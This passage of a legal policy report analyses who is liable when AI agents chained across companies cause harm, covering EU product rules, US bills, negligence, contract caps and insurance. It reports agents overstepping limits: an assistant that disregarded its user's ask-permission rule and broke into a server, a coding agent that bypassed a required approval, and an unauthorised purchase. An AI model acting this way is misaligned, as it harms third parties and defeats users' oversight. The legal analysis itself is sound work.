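A more direct remedy would be to let jurors assign fault to the AI system and have the judge add that fault to the deployer's share. Courts already do something similar with employees. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court treated the employer as 64% responsible. In the manuscript case, this would always produce the first juror's result and protect the victim's share as well as the user's.

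With a chain of agents, somebody would still have to decide which company is liable for the AI's share of the fault. The study treats the deployer and the model developer as one party because two corporations can settle this between themselves by contract. That may be reasonable for a victim facing two solvent companies, but it leaves out the choice between the two, which matters most for safety. In Alice's case, a juror who blamed the assistant would have to choose between the model developer and Y. The closest evidence Nguyen and colleagues cite is from Lima and colleagues, whose respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more.

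## How statutes and legal analysis treat agent chains now

A jury can divide blame only among the parties that the law lets a victim sue. The European Union has gone furthest in naming those parties, and it makes them jointly and severally liable. California has barred one defense but lets its courts decide how to divide losses. Congress is still debating drafts. None of these laws directly addresses an agent that chooses another company's agent on its own.

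### Who answers for a defective agent in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and it counts software as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. Liability is strict, so the victim has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

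The Directive calls the businesses it covers "economic operators". The middle column below is an interpretation, since the Directive does not mention agent chains.

| Operator | Likely counterpart in an agent chain | When it is liable |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | System provider, or a company that sells somebody else's agent under its own name | The agent is defective, even if the fault lies in a component that the manufacturer built in or agreed to connect |
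| Component manufacturer | Model developer or tool vendor | Its component is defective and made the agent defective |
| Modifier | Deployer that substantially changes an agent outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service | As if it were the manufacturer, except for defects in parts it did not affect |
| Importer or authorised representative | Company that brings a foreign agent into the EU, or represents its maker there | The manufacturer is outside the EU |
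| Distributor | Reseller | No EU-based operator is identifiable, and the reseller fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request |

The rule in the last row is very close to the duty to identify the responsible agent or pay. Online platforms where consumers buy from traders can have the same duty under certain conditions, so it might apply to a marketplace for agents. As with a tithing, naming a company is enough to meet the duty, even if that company has no money. The Directive lets governments set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public revenue.

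A deployer that only uses an agent is not on the list. If a hospital gives an agent far too many permissions and a defect in the agent then injures a patient, the manufacturer still owes the patient the full damages. National law determines whether the manufacturer can recover part of them from the hospital, and where it can't, the hospital has less reason to be careful.

It is unclear whether an agent that Alice's assistant finds through an Agent Card would count as a component. The test is whether the manufacturer, Y, authorised or consented to the connection. A court could decide that Y consented to every partner by letting the assistant choose freely, or that a manufacturer cannot consent to software it has never heard of. The first reading would give Y a strong reason to restrict the assistant's choice of partners.

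Even on the second reading, the assistant itself might be defective. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including products that connect to it. An assistant that accepts any partner may therefore be less safe than people are entitled to expect, even if each partner is safe by itself. Y could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence may work for one obscure combination of agents, but a missing limit on partners is easy to discover.

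### Losses that the Directive leaves out

Only people can claim under the Directive, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage. This matters more for AI agents than for toasters, because much of the harm they do is purely financial. If Alice's case happened in the EU, with a few extra victims, the results would probably be as follows:

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Z's longer outage | No | Z is a company |
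| Customers' losses to identity thieves | Probably not | The Directive covers destroyed or corrupted data, and the agent leaked theirs |
| A customer's erased family photographs | Yes | The customer did not use the data for work |
| A freelancer's erased client files | No | The freelancer used the data for work |
| A medically recognised psychological illness that the leak caused | Yes | It counts as personal injury |

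Neither group of claimants in the original case would therefore get much from the Directive. They could still sue under national negligence law, and the customers perhaps under data protection law, which the Directive leaves unchanged. So the EU's strict liability gives companies much less incentive to stop agents from breaking into servers than its list of liable companies suggests.

### Recovering the money, and proving the claim

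Suppose instead that an agent's defect ruins $100,000 worth of household property, and responsibility falls 20% on the model developer, 50% on a small tool vendor and 30% on the system provider. The homeowner can collect the full amount from the system provider, which can then pursue the other two under national law. However, the Directive allows a manufacturer to waive by contract its claim against a small software supplier. If the system provider has done so, it recovers $20,000 from the developer and bears the remaining $80,000.

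That gives the system provider a reason to check the vendor's code. The vendor can relax somewhat, but the waiver doesn't bind the homeowner, who could still sue the vendor directly. A contract also can't limit what the homeowner may claim from any of them.

The rules on proof may matter as much as the rules on payment. Once a claimant makes a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Defendants can rebut these presumptions.

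This pressures a company that hides its logs, much as *Ybarra* pressured the surgical team. It works less well against a company that never kept logs, because the duty covers only evidence the defendant has. The victim would then have to rely on the presumption for technically difficult cases, which requires some evidence that a defect is likely.

### California and Colorado

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from asserting as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as Srinivasan explains in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. Air Canada tried roughly this defense in the case over its chatbot.

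Under AB 316, Y and the model developer in Alice's case could no longer argue that the assistant acted on its own, but each could still blame the other. Srinivasan points out that when agents from three companies are involved, the law does not settle which company is liable for the result. AB 316 therefore makes it harder for all the defendants to avoid liability at once, but it gives no particular defendant a reason to expect to pay damages.

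Colorado's 2026 law divides fault between developers and deployers only in discrimination cases. It suits disputes like *Mobley v. Workday*, where a vendor's software screened applicants for employers, but it would not help Z.

### Proposals in Brussels and Washington

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new liability rules. One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, wants the rules to cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, already provides a full rulebook.

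The intrusion into Hugging Face illustrates the two sides' disagreement. The product rules would give Hugging Face no claim because it is a company. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, describes lawmakers' concern that European businesses lack full protection when AI companies' experiments go wrong. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can demand information from developers and fine them, but a fine would not compensate Hugging Face.

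In the United States, the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, experts doubt that existing law covers agents that act against everyone's wishes. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects the policy to lead to conflicts over who pays. Several proposals would change the law, but all of them were still bills or drafts in October 2026:

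- **AI Agent Accountability Act.** Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced this bill, which would make operators and developers liable for hacking by agents, in both civil and criminal law.
- **AI LEAD Act.** A summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee says that this bill would apply product liability law to AI systems and let private parties sue developers, for example over a defective design or a missing warning.
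- **CLAIM Act.** This draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports.
- **RISE Act.** Senator Lummis's bill would keep professionals such as doctors and lawyers responsible for checking the AI tools they use, while requiring developers to disclose their models' specifications. Lummis says it gives AI no "blanket immunity", according to PYMNTS.

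The Hawley–Murphy bill comes closest to Alice's case. As 葉 (2026) describes it in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The test for developers is much easier to meet. Alice had no idea that her assistant might break into anything, but a company that tests its models probably knows how well they can hack.

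Congress might also override existing state AI laws. A draft that senators were negotiating in September would do so, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In exchange, developers would owe a duty of care. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could ask them to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier House draft that would suspend state laws for three years. Either draft could affect AB 316 and the Colorado law, depending on the final wording.

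### Alice's case under ordinary negligence law

IMDA's working group analysed the case of Alice's assistant element by element, mainly under Singapore law. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell below the required standard, that this caused the loss, and that the loss was not too remote.

**Duty.** The group generally agreed that carelessness by any of the parties could foreseeably harm Z and its customers. For a duty of care, Singapore courts also require a sufficiently close relationship. Y may not have such a relationship with people connected to it only by having stored documents with Z. If Y owes them a duty, it may owe one to everyone. However, companies that sell agents for large-scale use know the agents will affect strangers, and some members thought a company's control over an agent could justify the duty.

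**Breach.** Here the group started from what each party controlled.

| Party | What it might reasonably have done | Difficulty for the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and tell Y about known weaknesses | It can't foresee every use of the model |
| Tool vendor | Perhaps block websites that it knows to be harmful | The tool correctly carried out the actions that the model chose |
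| Y | Test how often the assistant ignores instructions, and build in human approval | It warned users about unexpected actions |
| Alice | Tell the assistant to ask permission, and monitor it | She did the first, and the second could be a heavy burden |
| Z | Perhaps use puzzles that keep software out | It took industry-standard security measures |

Z is in the table because a claimant's own carelessness can reduce the damages it recovers. Z could also be liable to its customers if its security was poor.

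**Causation.** The assistant's written reasoning suggests that it understood Alice's rule and disregarded it. If so, stricter wording from her would probably have made no difference, and the evidence points towards the developer and Y. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always accurately explain why it acted. If someone had saved a working copy of the assistant, investigators could check by re-running it with a stricter instruction.

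Remoteness depends on whether a defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, not the exact way it happened. IMDA gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. Its operator might not have foreseen theft but should have foreseen that bad trading could lose people money, which may be enough. In Alice's case, much depends on how broadly the court describes the harm. Financial loss is easy to foresee from an agent that holds a credit card, but a data breach at a cloud company is harder to foresee from one that books restaurants.

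Some members replied that everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly, so anyone who builds or uses one has accepted that risk. This goes too far if it makes every harm foreseeable, but particular kinds of behaviour do become foreseeable as examples accumulate. One member described a coding agent that needed the head of engineering to approve a change. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent got around the approval and released the change. A company that has heard of that case, or of the Melbourne gym booking, would find it hard to claim that it never expected an agent to bypass someone who was unavailable.

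Foreseeability therefore gives companies a stronger reason to guard against failures that others have already reported, but much less reason to guard against new ones. This incentive depends on companies disclosing their incidents. The group also accepted that every party in Alice's case might have taken reasonable care, and Z and its customers would then bear the loss.

### Strict liability, with one company paying first

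IMDA's group then considered a rule that would avoid that result:

1. The law names a group of companies, such as the model developer, the system provider and the deployer.
2. A victim can claim from any of them without proving fault.
3. The companies divide the loss afterwards according to their responsibility, including how much control each one had.

The third step could take years, because it needs the same technical evidence as a negligence case. A variation would name in advance one party to pay the victim first, chosen either because it can afford to pay or because it is closest to the harm. For a consumer assistant, these criteria may conflict, because Y is closest but the model developer may have far more money. If the law names the developer, the victim gets paid, but the developer then has to get evidence from Y about how the assistant worked.

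The group's example leaves out tool vendors. A vendor outside the named group would not be strictly liable, so it would need another reason to take care, such as the risk of a negligence claim or a contractual duty.

Members disagreed about whether any such rule was suitable. Critics worried about open-ended liability, because strict liability has traditionally covered dangerous activities or defective products with a fairly clear scope, while an agent's mistakes can spread in many directions. Companies might stay out of a market if they can't estimate what they could owe. Supporters answered that victims should not have to trace a fault through several opaque systems, and that liability would encourage companies to give products a narrower purpose and better safeguards.

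Some members saw a precedent in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an English case in which water from a reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Its rule makes a landowner liable, even without negligence, if something dangerous escapes from the land. Others did not want to class AI agents as dangerous things. The comparison seems fairer for an agent that can break into servers than for one that can only read a calendar.

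The group considered several compromises, including a cap on damages and a rule that covers only high-risk uses or consumer cases. A cap would make the exposure easier to insure, but, like insolvency, it would weaken the incentive to reduce losses above the amount a company can be made to pay. A company whose liability stops at $100,000 has little financial reason to reduce a loss from $1,000,000 to $500,000. American reactor owners also have capped liability, but they are subject to licensing and inspections as well.

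Another suggestion was to limit liability by the number of steps between a company and the harm. Under a one-step limit, Y might be liable for the agent that its assistant called, but not for a third agent further along. Y could then protect itself by placing a poorly funded intermediary between its assistant and the risky work. Such a limit would need an exception for companies that lengthen the chain themselves.

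The other main objection was moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when somebody else pays. Users might supervise their agents less, and companies that had invested in testing would face the same liability as those that hadn't. The counterargument was that even a responsible developer chose to release something it knew to be unpredictable.

The argument about companies is weaker than it sounds because, although strict liability treats careful and careless companies alike after an accident, careful companies have fewer accidents. In the earlier two-firm example, a solvent firm would take care if it bore the whole loss but not if it bore half, so the firm loses its incentive because the loss is shared, not because liability is strict. Dividing the loss according to responsibility can restore part of that incentive if courts can work out who was responsible.

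The concern about careless users is harder to dismiss when an agent injures strangers, because reducing a careless victim's damages does not affect a careless user who is not the victim. The law could keep users liable for negligence alongside the companies' strict liability, though an ordinary person could rarely pay for the damage from a break-in at a cloud provider.

### Agents that choose one another

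The working group's case involved a fixed set of companies. Srinivasan considers a chain in which one company's agent hands work to a second company's agent, which calls a third, without any person choosing that combination. Three established doctrines are difficult to apply to such a chain.

The component-parts doctrine distinguishes a company that assembles a product from those that supply its parts. It assumes that someone chose the parts in advance. If Alice's assistant finds a booking agent by itself, a court would have to decide whether the company providing the assistant "assembled" a product from a part it had never specified. The EU's test of consent to a connection is one possible approach, but the answer remains uncertain.

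Employer liability requires a principal who authorised the agent to act. Y authorised its assistant to book classes, but the further delegation happened between two pieces of software. A deployer may not know which agents worked for it. Employer liability is also harder to apply because the second agent's operator looks more like an independent contractor than an employee.

Joint liability is more promising, because the victim does not have to prove each company's share of the responsibility. But the victim still has to show that a particular company contributed to the harm. Srinivasan argues that this is nearly impossible without a record of what the agents passed to each other at each hand-off, and that most systems don't keep one.

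She therefore wants regulators to require a log of every hand-off, showing which agent acted, what it received and produced, and who built it. A standard form of ID would link each agent to its developer. Some of the technology exists, including OpenTelemetry's common format for recording agents' actions, but no law requires companies to use it throughout a chain.

### Competing ways to divide the loss

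Srinivasan offers legislators a choice of joint and several liability, proportional fault, or a presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent (the agent that assigns the work) is primarily responsible. That developer could rebut the presumption by proving that another party was to blame.

The three options differ most when records are missing. Suppose Alice's assistant, provided by company Y, calls two other companies' agents, $100,000 in damage follows, and nobody can reconstruct what happened. Under proportional fault, a court has no basis for dividing fault. Under joint and several liability, the victim may be unable to link any company to the damage. Under the presumption, Y pays. This gives Y a direct reason to keep logs, which it needs to rebut the presumption, and to let its assistant work only with partners that keep logs too.

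The presumption also covers agents that are safe alone but dangerous together. Y could not point to another culprit, so it would bear the loss and have a reason to restrict untested combinations. But the operators of the other agents would have little reason to help unless Y could recover something from them, and the victim could collect only what Y was able to pay. Adding joint liability for every company that the logs connect to the harm would reduce both problems.

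In a longer chain, it may be hard to say which agent is orchestrating, because the second agent also hands out work when it calls a third. Legislators could apply the presumption at each hand-off, so that each company answers first for the partners its own agent selected.

Another approach considers how the person and the agent interact. IMDA's paper observes that some interfaces make it harder for users to understand, monitor and stop what an agent is doing, which could affect how much responsibility they should bear. It suggests matching human oversight to risk, so that an agent can take routine steps alone but needs approval for significant ones. Alice did well by that standard because she asked for a say in important decisions. She never got one, so responsibility shifts towards Y and the model developer. If she had approved the break-in after a clear warning, she would deserve much more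 of the blame.

This analysis can divide a loss fairly between a user and the companies, but it gives little guidance on how the companies should divide their share. It could also tempt providers to ask for approval constantly, so that users click "yes" without reading and take on the liability. Courts would need to ask whether a reasonable non-technical user could have understood the request.

### Whether negligence law is enough

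Most of IMDA's working group thought that the common law, including contract and negligence, could handle many cases with some adaptation. Its members included people from OpenAI, Meta and Google, who took part in a personal capacity. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, gave similar testimony to a Senate subcommittee, calling the common law "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But Ohm also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, so the testimony supports using existing law more than it supports relying on existing law alone.

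Courts already know how to compare several parties' fault, and they can revise a standard of care as technology changes, whereas a statute may fix roles that soon become outdated. Members of the working group who favoured relying on courts added that evidence is hard to obtain in many other kinds of case too. Others thought AI agents posed a different problem, because even complete access to a model's code may not show why it acted as it did.

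Negligence law looks adequate when a company has skipped an obvious precaution and left records of it, as with Anthropic's misconfigured tests. It gives companies much less reason to prevent harm when nobody can find the fault, or when every company met the standard and the combination still failed. It also develops only through lawsuits, and of those who say they were harmed in the ten recorded incidents, only Amazon has publicly gone to court.

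## Contracts and insurance: how firms pass liability along the chain

A court may order one company to pay the victim, but a contract can shift that cost to another company. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss, usually what they owe to a third party. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other, and a disclaimer removes promises that the law would otherwise add to the contract, such as a promise that the product works.

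These clauses generally bind only the parties who agreed to them, a rule called privity. IMDA's group noted that privity also usually prevents outsiders from enforcing protections in other people's contracts. In Alice's case, Y's terms make her responsible for what the assistant does. Z never accepted those terms, so they don't stop Z from suing Y. Y could then use them to try to recover from Alice any money it paid Z, though consumer law might prevent that.

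### What AI companies promise their business customers

Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic will defend a customer and pay the judgment if someone claims that the customer's paid use of Claude infringed a copyright or other intellectual property right. The indemnity does not cover claims that arise from combining Claude with other companies' technology, as most agents do. The terms also provide no indemnity for harms such as an agent breaking into a server.

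For most other losses, a customer can recover at most the fees it paid in the previous 12 months, and nothing for indirect losses such as lost profits or data. The cap applies even to negligence and strict product liability.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement has a similar indemnity and cap, but lifts the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms, a newer version took effect in January 2026, so some details may have changed.

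Tool vendors use similar clauses. Linear's *Terms of Service Changes* (2026) describes new terms for its software, with an indemnity for intellectual property claims and liability caps that protect both sides. Suppliers offer even less protection for products they are still testing, as Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* and Google Cloud's equivalent terms show.

| Terms | Outsiders' claims that the supplier covers | Cap on most other losses |
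|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business customers | Intellectual property | 12 months' fees |
| OpenAI, business customers (May 2025) | Intellectual property | 12 months' fees |
| Anthropic, test versions | None | $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less |
| Google Cloud, test versions | None | $25,000 or the usual cap, whichever is less |

In return, customers promise to cover some claims against the AI companies. OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires them to cover its costs when a third party brings a claim related to an application they built. Anthropic's customers must cover claims related to their inputs or to forbidden uses, except to the extent that Anthropic broke the law or the contract. Almost everything an agent does begins with an input, so Anthropic could try to read this clause broadly.

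Neither company's liability cap applies to indemnities, so a customer who promises to protect the developer takes on unlimited liability. The developer's own liability for a badly behaved model is usually capped at a year's fees. Large customers may negotiate better terms. Both companies also send disputes with customers to arbitration, which is usually private, so the public may never learn who ultimately paid for an accident.

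### Terms written for agents

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make customers responsible for the actions and purchases of "dots" (the company's personal agents) and similar features. Customers decide what access and authority to give an agent, and must supervise it in proportion to what could go wrong. They also use third-party apps at their own risk.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes an incident from February 2025 in which an experimental OpenAI agent spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without permission, despite safeguards that OpenAI had built to prevent such purchases. Under the current terms, the customer would be responsible for the transaction and have to take up the error with the bank or payment company. OpenAI would still have its reputation to protect, but the terms give it little direct financial reason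 to improve its safeguards.

Google Cloud also added terms for "Agentic AI Services" in April 2025 and a definition of those services in early 2026, according to its log (Google Cloud, 2026). According to a machine-generated summary in ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, an October 2026 change extended customers' duty to indemnify Google to cover breaches involving AI agents.

Merchants also get little protection. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* cap the company's total liability to a merchant at $1,000.

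### A $1,000,000 judgment and a $50,000 cap

Suppose a court orders a deployer to pay a victim $1,000,000. The deployer paid the model developer $50,000 in fees over the past year, and their contract caps what the deployer can recover from the developer at that amount. Even if the model caused the whole accident, the deployer bears at least $950,000. It may recover nothing, because the developer can argue that the judgment is an indirect loss or that the developer made no promise about how the model would behave.

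In the earlier two-firm example, the developer could spend $30,000 on testing and lower the chance of such a loss by four percentage points. Whether the testing pays depends on what the developer would finally owe:

| Situation | Developer finally pays | Testing saves it | Worth $30,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim can sue only the deployer; the cap applies | $50,000 | $2,000 | No |
| Victim can sue the developer, which bears the whole loss | $1,000,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
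| The same, but a solvent deployer must indemnify the developer | $0 | $0 | No |
| The same, but the deployer has only $100,000 | $900,000 | $36,000 | Yes |

Letting victims sue developers directly has little effect on safety if a rich customer has promised to cover the developer's losses. It has much more effect if the customer is poor, because the promise is then worth little. A legislature that wants developers to take more care could refuse to enforce these indemnities to the extent that the developer was at fault.

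A cap based on fees is also unrelated to the harm an agent can do. If competition halves the price of a model, the developer's maximum liability to each customer halves too, although the agent can still delete the same database.

### Whether firms will bargain their way to safety

A well-known argument, associated with the economist Ronald Coase, is that how the law divides the loss between the firms should not matter much. If the law puts the whole loss on the deployer, the developer's testing is worth $40,000 to the deployer and costs the developer $30,000. The deployer could pay $35,000 for it, leaving both firms $5,000 better off. If the law instead puts the loss on the developer, the developer pays for the testing itself. The testing happens either way, provided that the law makes one of the firms pay the victim and bargaining is easy.

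IMDA's paper warns that if the allocation of liability is left to the market, parties with less bargaining power may end up accepting most of the risk. This by itself doesn't necessarily prevent useful testing, since a powerful developer could run the tests and charge for them. But a small customer that would save $500 from a safer model can't spend $10,000 on lawyers to negotiate for one, so it accepts the standard terms.

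A more serious problem arises when deployers cannot tell how safe a model is. In the earlier example of 1,000 small deployers, a $300,000 safeguard would halve each one's 1% yearly chance of causing a $100,000 loss. That is worth $500 a year to a deployer that can pay for its accidents. The developer could charge each of them $400 more and gain $100,000 after paying for the safeguard, but only if they believed the model was safer. Deployers with just $10,000 would not pay the extra $400 even then, because the safeguard would save each of them only $50 a year.

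A developer could make its claim more believable by offering to reimburse customers' losses. The offer would cost $500 per customer with the safeguard and $1,000 without it, so it would cost less for a developer with a safer model. Anthropic's cap and the one in OpenAI's 2025 agreement both depend on fees, so they don't help customers tell which model is safer. But full reimbursement would give deployers less reason to supervise their agents.

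When agents find each other through an Agent Card, their makers may have no contract with each other. Without one, no cap or indemnity applies between the companies, and what they owe each other depends on ordinary law. The choice of allocation rule is likely to matter most in these cases.

An Agent Card could carry contract terms for the calling agent to accept. *Quoine* suggests that a deal between two programs can bind their owners, although both companies in that case had already agreed to the exchange's rules. Standard terms could settle who pays before the work starts, but an agent that accepts any terms it is offered could waive its operator's claims.

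### When an insurer makes a company safer

Insurance can spread the cost of accidents without preventing any. Suppose a deployer has a 1% chance a year of owing $100,000, and can halve it by spending $200 on making a person approve every deletion. Whether it does so depends on the policy:

| Policy | Approval saves the deployer | Worth $200? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $500 | Yes |
| Full cover, at a price that ignores precautions | $0 | No |
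| The same, but the deployer pays the first $50,000 | $250 | Yes |
| Full cover, with a $500 discount for approval | $500 | Yes |

Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Insuring emerging risks from AI* that AI insurers could tie premiums to safety standards and certification, much as car insurers encourage safer driving with advice and discounts. This works only if the insurer can check a precaution cheaply and knows roughly how many accidents it prevents. Where premiums don't reflect a customer's own conduct, as with most American doctors' malpractice insurance, the insurer mainly spreads the cost of claims across its customers.

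An insurer that pays for a deployer's accident usually takes over the deployer's claim against anyone else responsible, along with any limits on that claim. In the $1,000,000 case, the deployer's insurer could recover no more than $50,000 from the developer, so it has a stronger reason to inspect the deployer than to sue the developer. It could still influence developers by charging more to cover agents built on a model with a bad record.

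### Shared models and insurers' exclusions

Insurers normally rely on accidents happening independently. If 1,000 deployers each have a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss in a year, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If they all use the same model, and a flaw makes every agent fail in one year out of 100, the average cost is still $1 million a year, but the insurer owes $100 million in the bad year. Weil and colleagues warn of this correlation because a few developers supply the models behind many applications.

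Insurers can respond by limiting their total payments or excluding the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard generative AI exclusions, drafted by the data company Verisk, to general liability policies. An exclusion gives a solvent deployer a stronger reason to be careful, because the deployer must pay for accidents itself. It does little to change the incentives of a nearly insolvent deployer, and the victim loses a source of compensation.

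To price the risk instead of excluding it, insurers need data on how often agents cause harm. Past claims are a poor guide when a developer can replace the model halfway through a policy. Weil and colleagues argue that insurers will need new methods to quantify these risks. An insurer could also require notice of major model changes and adjust the premium after new tests.

### Making insurance compulsory

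Weil and colleagues recommend compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, similar to the car insurance most drivers must have. Several members of the group worked for the Japanese insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa or its research laboratory, and insurers would gain business from such a law.

The best argument for compulsory insurance concerns judgment-proof firms, which have too little money to pay for the harm they might cause. A deployer with $10,000 won't spend $200 on having a person approve deletions if that reduces its expected liability by only $50. If the law requires $100,000 of cover, and approval lowers the premium from $1,000 to $500, the same deployer has good reason to pay for approval. If it earns only $800 a year from its agent, it can't afford to run the agent without approval. If the premium ignored precautions, the insurance would still protect victims, but it would not reward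 approval.

There are several objections:

- **Insurers may refuse.** If nobody sells the required policy, the law in effect bans the activity, even for careful companies. Small vendors would probably lose access first.
- **Some losses are too large.** Weil and colleagues mention possible damages of hundreds of billions of dollars, beyond what insurers may be able to cover. They propose wider use of punitive damages for such risks, so that companies face some of the cost before a catastrophe happens.
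- **Some operators will ignore the law.** Anonymous and foreign operators may not buy insurance unless marketplaces and calling agents insist on it.
- **The policy may not pay.** Liability insurance normally pays only when the insured company is liable. If negligence law finds neither operator at fault for a dangerous pair of agents, their insurers owe the victim nothing.

Strict liability would solve the last problem. Haykel discusses another option, a no-fault scheme that compensates victims without deciding who was to blame. Whether such a scheme also prevented accidents would depend on how it was funded. A flat charge on every company would give none of them a reason to improve safety. Companies would have some reason if their contributions rose with the number of accidents involving their agents or models, and the scheme would need to know only which companies were involved in each accident.
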